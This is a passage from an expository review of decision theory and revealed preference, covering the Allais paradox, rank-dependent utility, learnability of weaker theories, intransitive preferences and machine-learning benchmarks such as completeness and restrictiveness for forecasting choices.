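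Many people take the certain million and then the 10% chance of 5 million, but the pattern is not universal. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, cited by Dembo and colleagues, reviewed 81 experiments and called it "a fragile empirical finding". It tends to appear when some probabilities are small or the prizes are large and hypothetical. People may also change their minds. When Allais questioned Leonard Savage, a leading expected utility theorist, in 1952, Savage first chose against his own theory, then decided he had made a mistake and corrected it.

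A person with the Allais pattern can still have transitive preferences, because the two choices involve four different lotteries and form no cycle. But no expected utility function fits both choices, because taking the certain million requires $q$ above 10/11 and taking the 10% chance of 5 million requires $q$ below 10/11.

The forecasts that fail are those that use independence to infer the agent's choice between one pair of lotteries from its choice between another. For instance, if $q$ were above 10/11, the agent would take a 50% chance of 1 million over a 40% chance of 5 million. Without independence, taking the certain million no longer implies that preference.

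Forecasts that need only transitivity and dominance still hold. The agent took a 10% chance of 5 million over an 11% chance of 1 million, so it would also take a 12% chance of 5 million over that 11% chance. It would still take the certain million over a lottery with a 9% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 2% chance of nothing, because that lottery is worse than the one it turned down for the certain million.

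An analyst could keep the independence axiom by treating "nothing, after turning down a certain million" as a worse prize than plain nothing. But this creates the same problem as distinguishing coffee on a relaxed day from coffee before a meeting. The prize now depends on the menu, and the analyst cannot tell from past choices how bad it would be on a new menu.

### Rank-dependent utility

Economists have instead developed theories that keep transitivity and dominance but weaken independence. One of the most prominent is rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982. In this theory, the weight on a prize depends on its probability and on how it ranks among the lottery's other prizes.

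Let $p_0$ be the probability of nothing, and let $g$ be an increasing function with $g(0) = 0$ and $g(1) = 1$. The value of a lottery over the three prizes is

$$V = q\,[\,g(p_0 + p_1) - g(p_0)\,] + 1 - g(p_0 + p_1),$$

where $q$ is now simply the utility of 1 million. If $g(p) = p$, this is expected utility. Suppose instead that $g(0.01) = 0.05$, $g(0.89) = 0.79$, $g(0.90) = 0.80$ and $q = 0.9$. The certain million is then worth 0.90 and the risky alternative 0.875. In the other choice, the 11% chance of 1 million is worth 0.189 and the 10% chance of 5 million is worth 0.20. This agent has the Allais pattern because it treats a 1% risk of getting nothing like a 5% risk, and a 10% chance of the top prize like a 20% chance.

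The agent is still predictable, but the forecaster now needs both $q$ and the value of $g$ at every cumulative probability that matters for the new choice. The three values above would help with other lotteries that use the same probabilities, but would only loosely constrain predictions about a choice involving a 50% chance.

### How much more there is to learn

In *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, Basu and Echenique (2020) work out how quickly the need for data grows when a theory relaxes independence. They consider choices where nobody knows the probabilities. Each option gives a payoff in each state, or way things could turn out, such as rain or sunshine. An expected utility agent assigns its own probabilities to the states.

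Some common choices do not fit any such probabilities. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on a fair coin than on either colour. Their choices would require red and black each to be less than 50% likely, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. Two rival theories allow for this behaviour.

In Choquet expected utility, the agent gives each event a weight, and the weights of two separate events need not add up to the weight of the two together. Suppose red and black each have a weight of 0.4, and the two together have a weight of 1. A bet that pays 100 on red and 60 on black guarantees 60 and adds 40 if the ball is red, so it is worth $60 + 0.4 \times 40 = 76$.

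In max-min expected utility, the agent considers a set of possible probabilities and values each option by its lowest expected utility across that set. If the probability of red could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the worst case for this bet is 0.4, which again gives a value of 76.

Basu and Echenique compare the theories by their VC dimension. They assume that the agent's utility is linear in money, so only its beliefs are unknown.

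| Number of states | Expected utility | Choquet expected utility | Max-min expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 252 to 1,025 | infinite |
| 20 | 20 | 184,756 to 1,048,577 | infinite |

The sample needed for reliable forecasts grows in proportion to the VC dimension. For expected utility, the sample grows linearly with the number of states, because each new state adds one unknown probability. For Choquet expected utility, it grows exponentially, because the agent can weight every combination of states separately, and 10 states have 1,024 combinations.

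For max-min expected utility with two states, the VC dimension is 2, because the set of probabilities is an interval with two ends. With three states, the set is a region of a triangle and can have any number of corners. A choice between a bet and a sure sum shows whether the region extends past a straight line. An experimenter can place any number of lines in the triangle so that, for any selection of them, some possible region extends past exactly those lines. Answers about some lines then give no information about the rest, and no sample size guarantees accurate predictions for every distribution of questions.

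Completeness and transitivity alone give an infinite VC dimension when there are infinitely many options, because choices from pairs with no option in common never restrict one another. Adding independence caps the dimension at one more than the number of states, even for agents who violate continuity or do not prefer more money.

These results do not rule out forecasting with the weaker theories. Basu and Echenique note that max-min expected utility has a finite VC dimension if the analyst limits the number of corners. The forecaster then needs some reason to believe that the limit holds.

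### Testing expected utility without known probabilities

Researchers can test expected utility with budget choices by replacing goods such as bread and milk with securities that each pay out in a different state. Independence implies that utility adds up across states, so an agent's payout in rain does not affect how much the agent values extra money in sunshine. This rules out some purchases that GARP permits.

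Suppose an investor buys 4 units of a rain security and 3 of a sun security when both cost 1. Later the rain security costs 2 and the sun security still costs 1, and the investor spends 22 on 10 units of rain and 2 of sun. These choices satisfy GARP because the later bundle would have cost 12 at the earlier prices, when the investor spent only 7. But a risk-averse expected utility maximiser gets less from an extra unit of a security when it already holds more of it. This investor bought more of the rain security and less of the sun security after rain became relatively more expensive, which is inconsistent with risk-averse expected utility maximisation whatever the probability of rain.

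Echenique and Saito generalised such comparisons into an axiom. Purchases satisfy it exactly when some probabilities and some risk-averse utility function can explain them. Their *Supplement to "Savage in the Market"* (2015) shows that agents who follow well-known rival theories can violate the axiom.

In *Decision making under uncertainty*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019) ran this test on students and on a panel representative of the US population. Subjects divided 100 tokens between two accounts that paid out in different events, and the exchange rates varied between rounds. The events depended on simulated stock prices or, in part of the laboratory experiment, on draws from a bag. Subjects did not know the probabilities.

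Most subjects satisfied GARP, but the vast majority violated expected utility. They usually bought less of a payoff when its price rose, as expected utility predicts, but did not respond strongly enough, and small mistakes did not account for the violations. Across all the samples, only one subject's choices fitted max-min expected utility but not expected utility, so the weaker max-min theory explained almost nothing more on these budgets, despite its infinite VC dimension.

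### Testing expected utility with known probabilities

Known probabilities make the test sharper. *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty* (Polisson, Quah and Renou, 2017) gives an example with two equally likely states, and the numbers here illustrate it.

| Prices | Payoffs chosen | A portfolio the investor could afford |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 10, 10 | 12, 9 |
| 2, 1 | 12, 12 | 10, 16 |
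| 3, 1 | 9, 16 | 10, 12 |

These purchases satisfy GARP. Under expected utility, however, the first two rows require

$$2u(10) \ge u(12) + u(9) \quad \text{and} \quad 2u(12) \ge u(10) + u(16).$$

Adding these gives $u(10) + u(12) \ge u(9) + u(16)$. In the last row, the investor chose 9 and 16 when 10 and 12 would have cost 1 less, which requires $u(9) + u(16) > u(10) + u(12)$. Someone who had seen the first two purchases and assumed expected utility would have ruled out the third, while GARP would have left it in the forecast set.

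Independence implies that a lottery giving each chosen portfolio with probability one third is strictly better than one giving each rejected portfolio with probability one third. This is a contradiction because the two lotteries have the same chances of each payoff. A rank-dependent investor can make all three purchases by putting a weight of two thirds on the worse payoff in each portfolio. With that weight, the investor chooses equal payoffs over a range of prices and moves away from them only when one security is cheap enough.

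Polisson and colleagues can test a whole list of purchases by assigning utility numbers only to zero and the amounts the investor chose, such as 9, 10, 12 and 16. A complete utility function fits the purchases if some set of numbers, increasing with the amounts, makes each chosen portfolio at least as good as every affordable portfolio built from these amounts, and strictly better than any that costs less. Unlike earlier tests, theirs does not assume risk aversion.

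They applied it to an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which 93 Berkeley students each made 50 choices between two securities. The two states were equally likely for 47 students and had probabilities of one third and two thirds for the other 46. The table from Polisson and colleagues shows how many students came close to satisfying each theory, meaning they had a CCEI of at least 0.9.

| Theory | Equal probabilities | Unequal probabilities |
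|---|---|---|
| GARP | 81% | 80% |
| Utility that respects dominance | 64% | 72% |
| Rank-dependent utility | 64% | 72% |
| Expected utility | 64% | 39% |

The tests had considerable power. Polisson and colleagues generated random choices that respected dominance to the same degree as the passing students' choices did. With equal probabilities, 13% of these simulated subjects passed the expected utility test and 25% passed the rank-dependent test. With unequal probabilities, 0% and 1% passed. Rank-dependent utility explained about a third more of the students in the unequal group while excluding nearly all random behaviour.

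### A harder test with three states

Dembo and colleagues used three equally likely states, which separate the theories better than two. They simulated subjects who respected dominance perfectly but otherwise chose at random. More than 80% of these subjects had an expected utility score above 0.9 with two states, compared with just over 20% with three.

In the experiment, 168 students at Berkeley and UCLA each chose from 50 budgets. Dembo and colleagues calculated three versions of the CCEI for each student: one for GARP, one for utility that respects dominance and one for expected utility. The share of students scoring above 0.95 was 63% for GARP, 28% for dominance and 16% for expected utility.

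Most of the shortfall from a perfect score arose without the independence axiom. The average score was 0.875 for utility that respects dominance and 0.852 for expected utility. For 85% of the students, the gap between a perfect score and the dominance score was larger than the gap between the dominance score and the expected utility score. A common way to violate dominance is to buy less of a cheaper security than of a more expensive one when all the states are equally likely, since swapping the amounts would give the same chances of each payoff for less money.

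Rank-dependent utility also respects dominance, so its score cannot be higher than the dominance score. For most of these students, it could therefore improve only slightly on expected utility. Dembo and colleagues report a similar result from Ellis, Kariv and Ozbay, who fitted specific formulas to the same data. Expected utility captured 85.1% of the predictable variation in choices, and the competing formulas captured 85.2%.

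Equal probabilities give independence a relatively easy test, however. The Allais pattern depends on a small chance of getting nothing when a million is nearly certain, and no state in this experiment had a probability below one third. In the Berkeley experiment, unequal probabilities were enough to make rank-dependent utility perform much better than expected utility. Dembo and colleagues also reanalysed the group with unequal probabilities and found that departures from consistency and dominance were just as significant as departures from independence. A forecaster has more reason to rely on independence when the new choice involves the same moderate probabilities as the old ones than when it involves near-certainty or a remote chance.

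### Forecasting with a weaker theory

Rank-dependent utility can still give definite forecasts if the data are rich enough. In a budget experiment with three equally likely states, the forecaster needs only two values beyond what expected utility requires, $g(1/3)$ and $g(2/3)$.

Polisson and colleagues checked how often the theory could settle a new comparison. For each of the 30 Berkeley students in the equal-probability group with a rank-dependent score above 0.9, they set aside one chosen portfolio and paired it with a random alternative that cost 10% less and was not obviously worse. In 50 of 60 comparisons, the student's other 49 choices determined which of the two the student should prefer. For the 24 students who also fitted a risk-averse version of the theory, the other choices did so in 46 of 48.

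In a second exercise, Polisson and colleagues used an experiment by Halevy, Persitz and Zrill, in which 207 students each chose from 22 budgets and then made nine choices between a sure sum and a lottery with two equally likely payoffs. They checked the forecasts against these 1,863 real choices.

| Version of rank-dependent utility | Choices it settled | Correct forecasts among these |
|---|---|---|
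| Any increasing utility function | 78 (4%) | 62% |
| Risk-averse utility functions only | 949 (51%) | 53% |
| A specific formula for utility | 1,863 (100%) | 56% |

Stronger assumptions produced forecasts for many more choices, but those forecasts were only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. The choices were unusually hard to predict because Halevy and colleagues had picked each pair of options so that two methods of fitting the same formula to the student's earlier choices would give opposite forecasts. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the theory would predict ordinary choices between lotteries.

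## From 2018: Predicting agents whose preferences are not transitive

Forecasts based on transitivity remain valid when agents violate independence, but some agents' preferences are not transitive either. From 2018, economists worked out when intransitivity affects forecasts and how much one can still predict about such agents.

### What transitivity saves

Suppose a forecaster wants to know what an agent would choose from each of the 4,950 possible pairs of 100 options. If the agent has a strict ranking, the forecaster can find it with at most 573 comparisons by binary insertion, which adds the options one at a time to a ranked list. The forecaster compares each new option with the one in the middle of the list, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. Each comparison roughly halves the number of places where the new option could go, so even the last option, with 100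 possible places, needs at most seven.

No method can guarantee identifying a ranking of 100 options with fewer than 525 yes-or-no questions. There are about $9.3 \times 10^{157}$ possible rankings but only about $5.5 \times 10^{157}$ possible sets of answers to 524 questions, so some rankings would give identical answers.

Without transitivity, each of the 4,950 choices could go either way regardless of the others, so the forecaster has to ask about every pair. After 573 comparisons, the other 4,377 choices would still be unknown.

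Binary insertion also doesn't reveal when the agent has no ranking, because the forecaster never asks a question whose answer follows from earlier ones. Suppose the agent chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a. A forecaster who has ranked a above b and then compares c with b will put c last and wrongly predict a over c. Comparing c with a instead would put c first, and the forecaster would wrongly predict c over b. To find the cycle, the forecaster has to ask about the pair whose order the earlier answers seem to imply.

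Because the method uses so few comparisons, it is sensitive to mistakes. If the last option is the agent's favourite but the agent mistakenly chooses the middle option over it, the forecaster will rank the favourite below 50 options that the agent likes less.

### From pairs to a menu of three

Even a complete set of pairwise choices may not determine what an agent will choose from a larger menu. If the agent above has to choose from a, b and c together, the data do not show which of its pairwise choices it will contradict.

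The agent may compare two options and then compare the winner with the third. If it starts with a and b, a wins and then loses to c. If it starts with b and c, b wins and then loses to a. The agent chooses whichever option comes last, so the forecaster needs to know the order.

Another agent might make the same pairwise choices but, when offered all three options, choose the one whose worst loss is smallest. If it prefers a to b by 5 units, b to c by 3 and c to a by 1, it will choose a, which loses by only 1, while b loses by 5 and c by 3. To predict a choice from three options, the forecaster therefore needs a theory of how the agent combines its comparisons, or data on choices from larger menus.

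### When transitivity matters for budgets

For purchases from budgets with only two goods, Rose's result shows that requiring transitivity makes no difference, because choices that satisfy WARP also satisfy SARP. With more than two goods, choices can satisfy WARP but form a cycle that violates SARP. David Gale constructed such a case in 1960, and the shopper who bought A, B and C in the earlier three-good example is another. But constructed examples do not show how often real budgets allow such a cycle.

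In *Transitivity of preferences*, Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock answer this with a condition on prices and spending alone. They first divide each set of prices by total spending, so that every budget equals 1. WARP and SARP are then equivalent for any purchases exactly when, for every three sets of prices, at least one set $p_1$ satisfies

$$p_1 \le \lambda p_2 + (1-\lambda)p_3 \quad \text{or} \quad p_1 \ge \lambda p_2 + (1-\lambda)p_3$$

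for some $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, where the inequality must hold for every good. They call this a triangular configuration.

The first inequality means that anything the shopper can afford on both the second and third budgets is also affordable on the first. Suppose the purchases form a cycle, with $x_1$ revealed preferred to $x_2$, $x_2$ to $x_3$, and $x_3$ to $x_1$. The shopper could afford $x_3$ on the second and third budgets, and therefore on the first. So $x_1$ is also revealed preferred to $x_3$, which reverses the last step and violates WARP. The second inequality means that anything affordable on the first budget is also affordable on at least one of the others, and a similar argument applies.

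The condition always holds when there are only two goods. Of any three budgets, one (the middle budget) has a relative price of bread that lies between those of the other two or equals one of them. Some weighted average of the other two sets of prices has the same relative price, so the averaged prices are either both at least as high as the middle budget's or both at least as low.

The prices in the earlier three-good example were (1, 2, 4), (2, 4, 1) and (4, 1, 2), and spending was 8 each time. Each set includes a good that costs 4 there but at most 2 in the other two sets, so no average of those two can reach 4. Each set also includes a good that costs 1 there but at least 2 in the others, so no average can be as low as 1. Neither inequality can hold, so the cycle is possible.

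Cherchye and his co-authors checked the condition for 1,585 Spanish households, each with eight observations of 15 goods. The budgets of 69.34% of the households satisfied it, so testing SARP instead of WARP could not have changed their results, whatever they bought. In British data for 1975 to 1999 with three categories of spending, only 55 of the 2,300 triples of years (2.39%) violated the condition.

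These figures show where cycles without direct reversals could arise, but they don't measure how often people have them. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (Youmbi, 2024) cites the Spanish results as evidence that more than 65% of the consumers violated transitivity, but the condition doesn't use data on what anyone bought.

A forecaster can check the condition for the past budgets together with the new one. If it holds, WARP and SARP give the same forecast set, so assuming transitivity doesn't narrow the forecast. The check must include the new budget because adding one budget to a list that satisfies the condition can allow a cycle that runs through every purchase and contains no shorter cycle, as Cherchye and his colleagues prove. Youmbi also cites earlier work in which replacing WARP with SARP narrowed the bounds on demand only slightly.

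Youmbi uses the British survey, which interviews different households each year, to test whether the spread of purchases at each year's prices could come from a population in which everyone has stable, transitive preferences. Youmbi finds evidence against this, but the data are compatible with a population in which everyone satisfies WARP. Because the households differ from year to year, the data cannot show a cycle in any one household's choices, so the result depends on assuming that the mix of preferences in the population did not change over time.

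### Utility for pairs of bundles

Afriat's theorem gives a utility function for any purchases that satisfy GARP. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues, 2020; results from the November 2025 version) proves a counterpart for agents who avoid only direct reversals. Its axiom is WGARP, a version of WARP that allows ties. It forbids a pair of purchases in which the first bundle is revealed preferred to the second and the second is strictly revealed preferred to the first.

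No utility function can represent a preference cycle, so the 2018 paper uses a preference function $r(x, y)$, which gives a number to each pair of bundles. The agent likes x at least as much as y when $r(x, y) \ge 0$. An ordinary utility function is the special case $r(x, y) = u(x) - u(y)$.

The theorem is that purchases satisfy WGARP exactly when a continuous preference function with two further properties rationalises them. The function must rise with the amount of every good in x, and if $r(x, y)$ is positive, $r(y, x)$ must be negative. An equivalent condition replaces the Afriat inequalities with

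$$R_{ji} \ge \lambda_{ji}\, p_j \cdot (x_j - x_i), \qquad R_{ji} = -R_{ij},$$

where every $\lambda_{ji}$ is positive. $R_{ji}$ takes the place of the utility difference $U_j - U_i$.

Unlike utility differences, the numbers $R_{ji}$ need not add up to zero around a cycle. In the earlier example, the shopper bought A for 8 when B cost 4, B when C cost 4, and C when A cost 4. The inequalities hold if $R = 4$ and $\lambda = 1$ for each of these three preferences, and $\lambda = 4$ for the same pairs in reverse order.

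Aguiar and colleagues also describe the agent as a group of selves. Suppose three selves rank a, b and c in the orders abc, bca and cab, and the majority decides. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. The agent's choices form a cycle, but the agent never reverses a choice between the same two options, because any two majorities share at least one self. If any one self could justify a choice alone, the agent could choose a over b on one occasion and b over a on another.

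### Budgets with no possible forecast

If past purchases satisfy GARP, any new budget contains at least one choice consistent with them. Aguiar and colleagues show that if the purchases satisfy only WGARP, a new budget may contain no consistent choice.

Their argument works for the shopper who bought A, B and C. Suppose each good's new price is the average of its three old prices, 7/3, and the shopper again has 8 to spend. Each old bundle contains 3 units and now costs 7, so whatever the shopper buys with the 8 is strictly revealed preferred to all three. But any bundle's cost at the new prices is the average of its costs on the three old trips. A bundle that costs 8 now must have cost 8 or less on at least one of those trips, when the shopper chose something else. Every possible purchase therefore violates WGARP.

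The forecast set is empty for any spending from 7 to 8. Below 7, the shopper can't afford any of the old bundles, so WGARP excludes nothing. A shopper with 8 to spend will probably still buy something, and doing so will directly reverse an earlier choice, but the axiom doesn't indicate which one. Aguiar and colleagues suggest that the lack of a best bundle may reflect indecision.

The same three purchases show that the shopper must dislike averages in at least some cases, which consistent purchases can't show. On every trip, the shopper could have bought 1.1 units of each good for 7.70 but chose A, B or C instead. The average of A, B and C is 1 unit of each good. If the shopper liked averages at least as much as extremes, this average would be at least as good as 1.1 units of each, which is impossible if more is better.

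Aguiar and colleagues prove that forecasts become possible again if purchases of $L$ goods contain no revealed preference cycle of $L$ or fewer purchases that includes a strict step. Every new budget then has at least one choice that satisfies WGARP together with the observed choices. With three goods, the forecaster has to check for cycles of two and three purchases but can ignore longer ones.

The proof uses a result from voting theory. With three selves and simple majorities, three majorities may share no member, which makes a three-step cycle possible. If there are four selves and three must agree, any three winning groups share a member, so the shortest possible cycle has four steps. A theorem by Norman Schofield guarantees that when any $L$ winning groups share a member, each budget contains at least one bundle of $L$ goods that no winning group would replace.

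This requirement is weaker than GARP. Aguiar and colleagues give four purchases of three goods that form a cycle of four but no shorter cycle. With these data, GARP gives an empty forecast set for every new budget, while WGARP always permits at least one choice. However, the theorem does not guarantee that the data will still be free of longer cycles once the forecast is added, so a second forecast built on the first could be empty.

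### Separating cycles from mistakes

A cycle in someone's choices may only be a mistake. Suppose a person ranks a above b above c but chooses the worse option 5% of the time between a and b, 5% between b and c, and 25% between a and c. If the person chooses once from each pair, the choices will form a cycle about 23% of the time.

Repeating the questions solves this problem, because the person will choose a over c about three times in four. Psychologists and economists have therefore looked for cycles in majority choices, where someone chooses a over b, b over c and c over a, each more than half the time.

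People can have majority cycles without ever having a cyclic preference. Suppose a person's tastes vary from one choice to the next, so that the ranking is abc, bca or cab with equal probability. The person then chooses a over b, b over c and c over a each two thirds of the time, and would choose each option equally often from a menu of all three. An agent with a fixed cyclic preference and some noise could produce the same pairwise frequencies but always choose a from the menu of three.

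Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use response times to tell noise from cyclic preferences. Two well-established findings are that when people are close to indifferent, they make more mistakes and take longer to decide. Mistaken choices should therefore tend to be slow. Let $p(x,y)$ be the share of choices in which a person picks x over y, and let $F(x,y)(t)$ be the share of those choices that take no longer than $t$. The data reveal a preference for x if

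$$p(x,y)\,F(x,y)(t) \ge p(y,x)\,F(y,x)(t)$$

for every $t$. In other words, whatever time limit one sets, the choices made within it include at least as many of x as of y.

The theorem covers any noise that averages to zero, even if it is lopsided or differs from pair to pair, provided stronger preferences lead to faster choices. If the condition holds for every pair in a cycle, and holds strictly for at least one time limit in the last pair, no model of this kind with transitive preferences can explain the data.

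Two people in an experiment by Kalenscher and colleagues show the difference. They chose repeatedly between lotteries that paid a sum with some probability and otherwise nothing.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | $500 at 29% over $475 at 32%: 55% of the time | $475 at 32% over $450 at 35%: 80% | $450 at 35% over $500 at 29%: 60% |
| 27 | $400 at 41% over $425 at 38%: 65% of the time | $425 at 38% over $450 at 35%: 90% | $450 at 35% over $400 at 41%: 60% |

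Persons 26 and 27 both have majority cycles. Person 26's response times do not satisfy the condition in the third choice, so the cycle could be noise. Person 27's response times satisfy it in all three choices.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to this experiment, in which 30 people made 200 choices each, and to one by Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro, in which 60 people made 960 choices each. They looked at every loop of options, such as a, b, c and back to a, and kept those where the method revealed a preference for every pair.

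| | Davis-Stober and colleagues | Kalenscher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loops with a majority cycle | 20.77% | 15.42% |
| Loops where the method revealed every preference | 20.82% | 54.25% |
| Share of these with a cyclic preference | 19.24% | 13.83% |

The figures are averages across people, who varied widely. In the second experiment, the share of cyclic preferences ranged from none to half.

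Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that cyclic preferences exist. The theorem rules out a very broad class of explanations, but it assumes the choice frequencies and response times are known exactly, and each pair in the smaller experiment came up only 20 times. Someone indifferent between a 35% chance of $450 and a 41% chance of $400 would have about a one in four chance of choosing the first at least 12 times out of 20. The evidence for any one person's cycle is therefore weaker than the evidence that majority cycles are not all slow mistakes.

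If a person's cyclic choices are mistakes, asking each question more often will uncover a ranking that predicts new choices well. If the preference itself is cyclic, repetition will only confirm the cycle, and any ranking of a, b and c will still mispredict at least one of the three pairs.

The CCEI does not distinguish between the two cases. The shopper who bought A, B and C has a CCEI of only 0.5, because each choice passed over a bundle that cost half as much. This shopper might make the same three purchases whenever those prices return, but a shopper with a firm ranking who was distracted on one trip could have the same score. The forecaster would have to test the same shopper again to find out whether the CCEI measures a lasting trait.

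### Predicting a stable cycle

A forecaster can predict a nontransitive agent well if the agent's cycles are stable and the forecaster models them well. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, the most common cycles in the two experiments came from people who accepted a series of small trade-offs and then reversed them all in a single choice. Person 27 twice gave up $25 for a 3-point higher chance of winning, but would not give up $50 for a 6-point higher chance.

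A person can produce this pattern by choosing the lottery with the better chance of winning when the prizes differ by less than $50, and the one with the larger prize otherwise. The experiment had five lotteries, ranging from a 29% chance of $500 to a 41% chance of $400 in steps of $25 and 3 percentage points. Someone who followed this rule would choose the better chance in the four pairs of neighbouring lotteries and the larger prize in the other six pairs. A forecaster who knew the rule would predict all ten choices correctly, but one who relied on a ranking of the five lotteries could predict at most eight.

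The forecaster also needs little data to apply this rule. Without any assumption, the forecaster would have to observe all ten comparisons among five options, or all 4,950 among 100. With the rule, the forecaster only has to find the threshold of $50 to predict choices between lotteries the person has never seen. As with a specific formula for utility, most of these predictions come from the assumed rule. If the person instead compares percentage differences in the sums, the forecasts could fail for much larger or smaller prizes.

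Economists have proposed several general theories of this kind. In regret theory, the value of an option depends on what the person would miss by rejecting the other. In salience theory, people give more weight to the differences between options that stand out. Both theories specify how strongly a person prefers one option to another without giving each option a value of its own. To predict choices from three or more options, a forecaster must add an assumption about how the comparisons combine.

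### Keeping the consistent part

A more cautious approach is to discard conflicting choices and forecast from the rest. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed keeping a preference for x over y only if the agent has chosen x when y was available and never chosen y when x was available. The forecast for a menu is then every option that no other option on the menu beats.

This method works poorly with pairwise data alone. The agent that chose a over b, b over c and c over a has never reversed itself, so the method keeps all three preferences. Every option on the menu of three then loses to another, so the method makes no forecast. Suppose the forecaster then sees the agent choose a from the menu of three. The agent has now chosen both a and c when the other was available, so the method drops its preference between them. It keeps a over b and b over c, so it forecasts a from the menu of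 three but allows either option from the menu of a and c.

Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, proposes a stricter rule for data on pairs. It keeps a preference for x over y only if, for every option z, the agent likes z at least as much as y whenever it likes z at least as much as x, and likes x at least as much as z whenever it likes y at least as much as z. The remaining preferences are always transitive, but they may leave many pairs unranked. Nishimura proves that this is the only rule that satisfies six conditions, including that it never infers a preference the agent's choices did not reveal and that it keeps any revealed preference that is not part of a cycle.

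For the cycle of a, b and c, the transitive core keeps none of the preferences, so any of the three options could be the forecast. If the agent also chooses a fourth option, d, over each of them, the core keeps those three preferences, and the forecast from all four options is d despite the cycle among the inferior options.

For the person who follows the $50 rule, the transitive core keeps only three of the ten preferences, those between lotteries whose sums differ by at least $75. It narrows a menu of all five lotteries to the three with the largest sums. It predicts no pair wrongly but leaves seven of them open, even though this person would choose the same way every time. Nishimura assumes that the agent has a transitive preference and that cycles come from mistakes. If the cycles are genuine, the core discards information that would help predict the next choice.

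*Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, by Bouacida and Martin, measures how much these two methods leave undecided. In their experimental data, 53% of the students made choices that contained a cycle. Every household's purchases also contained one. The table covers only people with cycles.

| | Students, Bernheim and Rangel's method | Students, transitive core | Households, Bernheim and Rangel's method | Households, transitive core |
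|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all pairs ranked | 80% | 76% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Average number of options in the forecast | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 | 1.60 |
| Selten's measure of predictive success | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Highest possible value | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Both methods usually narrowed the forecast to one or two options, even though everyone in the table had made inconsistent choices. The remaining preferences still contained a cycle for 19% of households under Bernheim and Rangel's method, but for none under the transitive core.

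These scores measure how precise the forecasts are, not how accurate. Bouacida and Martin calculated them on the same choices they used to infer the preferences, and both methods discard any preference that one of those choices contradicts. The forecast therefore always includes the option the person chose. They report that average predictive power was also high for choices outside the sample.

The household forecasts also cover only the bundles that the household bought at some point, at most 120. A household that buys dozens of products will rarely buy exactly the same quantities again.

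## From 2019: Economic theory against machine learning as a predictor

A forecaster can easily predict the choices of a person who follows the $50 rule, but only after thinking of the rule. A machine learning program instead searches a very large family of formulas for one that fits the observed choices, whether or not any preference could explain them. A forecaster who assumes rational preferences searches a much smaller family, and should need less data and make fewer mistakes on new choices if people come close to fitting that assumption. From 2019, economists and psychologists tested this by comparing the two approaches on the same data.

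### Completeness

A forecast's average error is hard to interpret on its own. People give different answers when they value the same lottery, so any formula that uses only the prizes and probabilities will be wrong about many of them. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, separate this unavoidable error from the error that a better theory could remove. They define a theory's completeness as the share of the achievable improvement over a naive forecast that the theory captures:

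$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{best}}},$$

where $E$ is the average squared error on held-out choices.

In one application, Fudenberg and colleagues studied how 179 students in Zurich valued 50 lotteries with two possible outcomes each. For each lottery, the students stated a certainty equivalent, the sure sum they considered as good as the lottery. The naive forecast was the lottery's expected value. For the best achievable forecast, the researchers used a lookup table, which predicts the average answer for that lottery in the training data. A lookup table needs many answers to each question, so it suits laboratory experiments better than records of real purchases.

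They compared expected utility with cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. In CPT, the value of a lottery that pays $z_1$ with probability $p$ and $z_2$ otherwise is

$$w(p)\,v(z_1) + (1-w(p))\,v(z_2), \qquad w(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}.$$

The function $v$ gives the value of money, with separate curves for gains and losses, and $w$ turns probabilities into decision weights. For lotteries with only gains, the model is a version of rank-dependent utility.

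| Forecast | Average squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| CPT | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

CPT's error is almost the same as the lookup table's, so nearly all of it comes from variation that the prizes and probabilities cannot explain. Expected utility scored poorly because its best-fitting utility function was almost a straight line, so its forecasts were close to the expected values.

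The fitted CPT weights violate independence. They give a 90% chance a weight of about 61%, a 50% chance 33% and a 45% chance 31%. If we ignore the slight curvature of $v$, a person with these weights values a 90% chance of 60 at about 37, and so prefers 40 for certain. If we halve both probabilities, the person values a 45% chance of 60 at about 19 and a 50% chance of 40 at about 13, and so prefers the riskier option. Independence rules out this reversal, because the second choice is the first with each option mixed with an even chance of nothing.

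### Restrictiveness

A theory can be highly complete because it describes the right pattern, or because it is flexible enough to fit almost any pattern. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure called restrictiveness that distinguishes the two. The analyst generates many artificial patterns of answers, fits the theory to each as closely as possible, and divides the average error by that of a simple baseline. A theory that can fit every pattern scores 0, and one that does no better than the baseline scores 1. Selten's area counts only the patterns that a theory fits exactly, while restrictiveness also reflects how closely it fits the rest.

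Liang reports that, in earlier work by Fudenberg and co-authors, CPT scored 0.28 on lotteries with two outcomes. Its 95% completeness is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than it first appears. CPT rules out more when lotteries have more outcomes, so a good fit on those lotteries would be stronger evidence.

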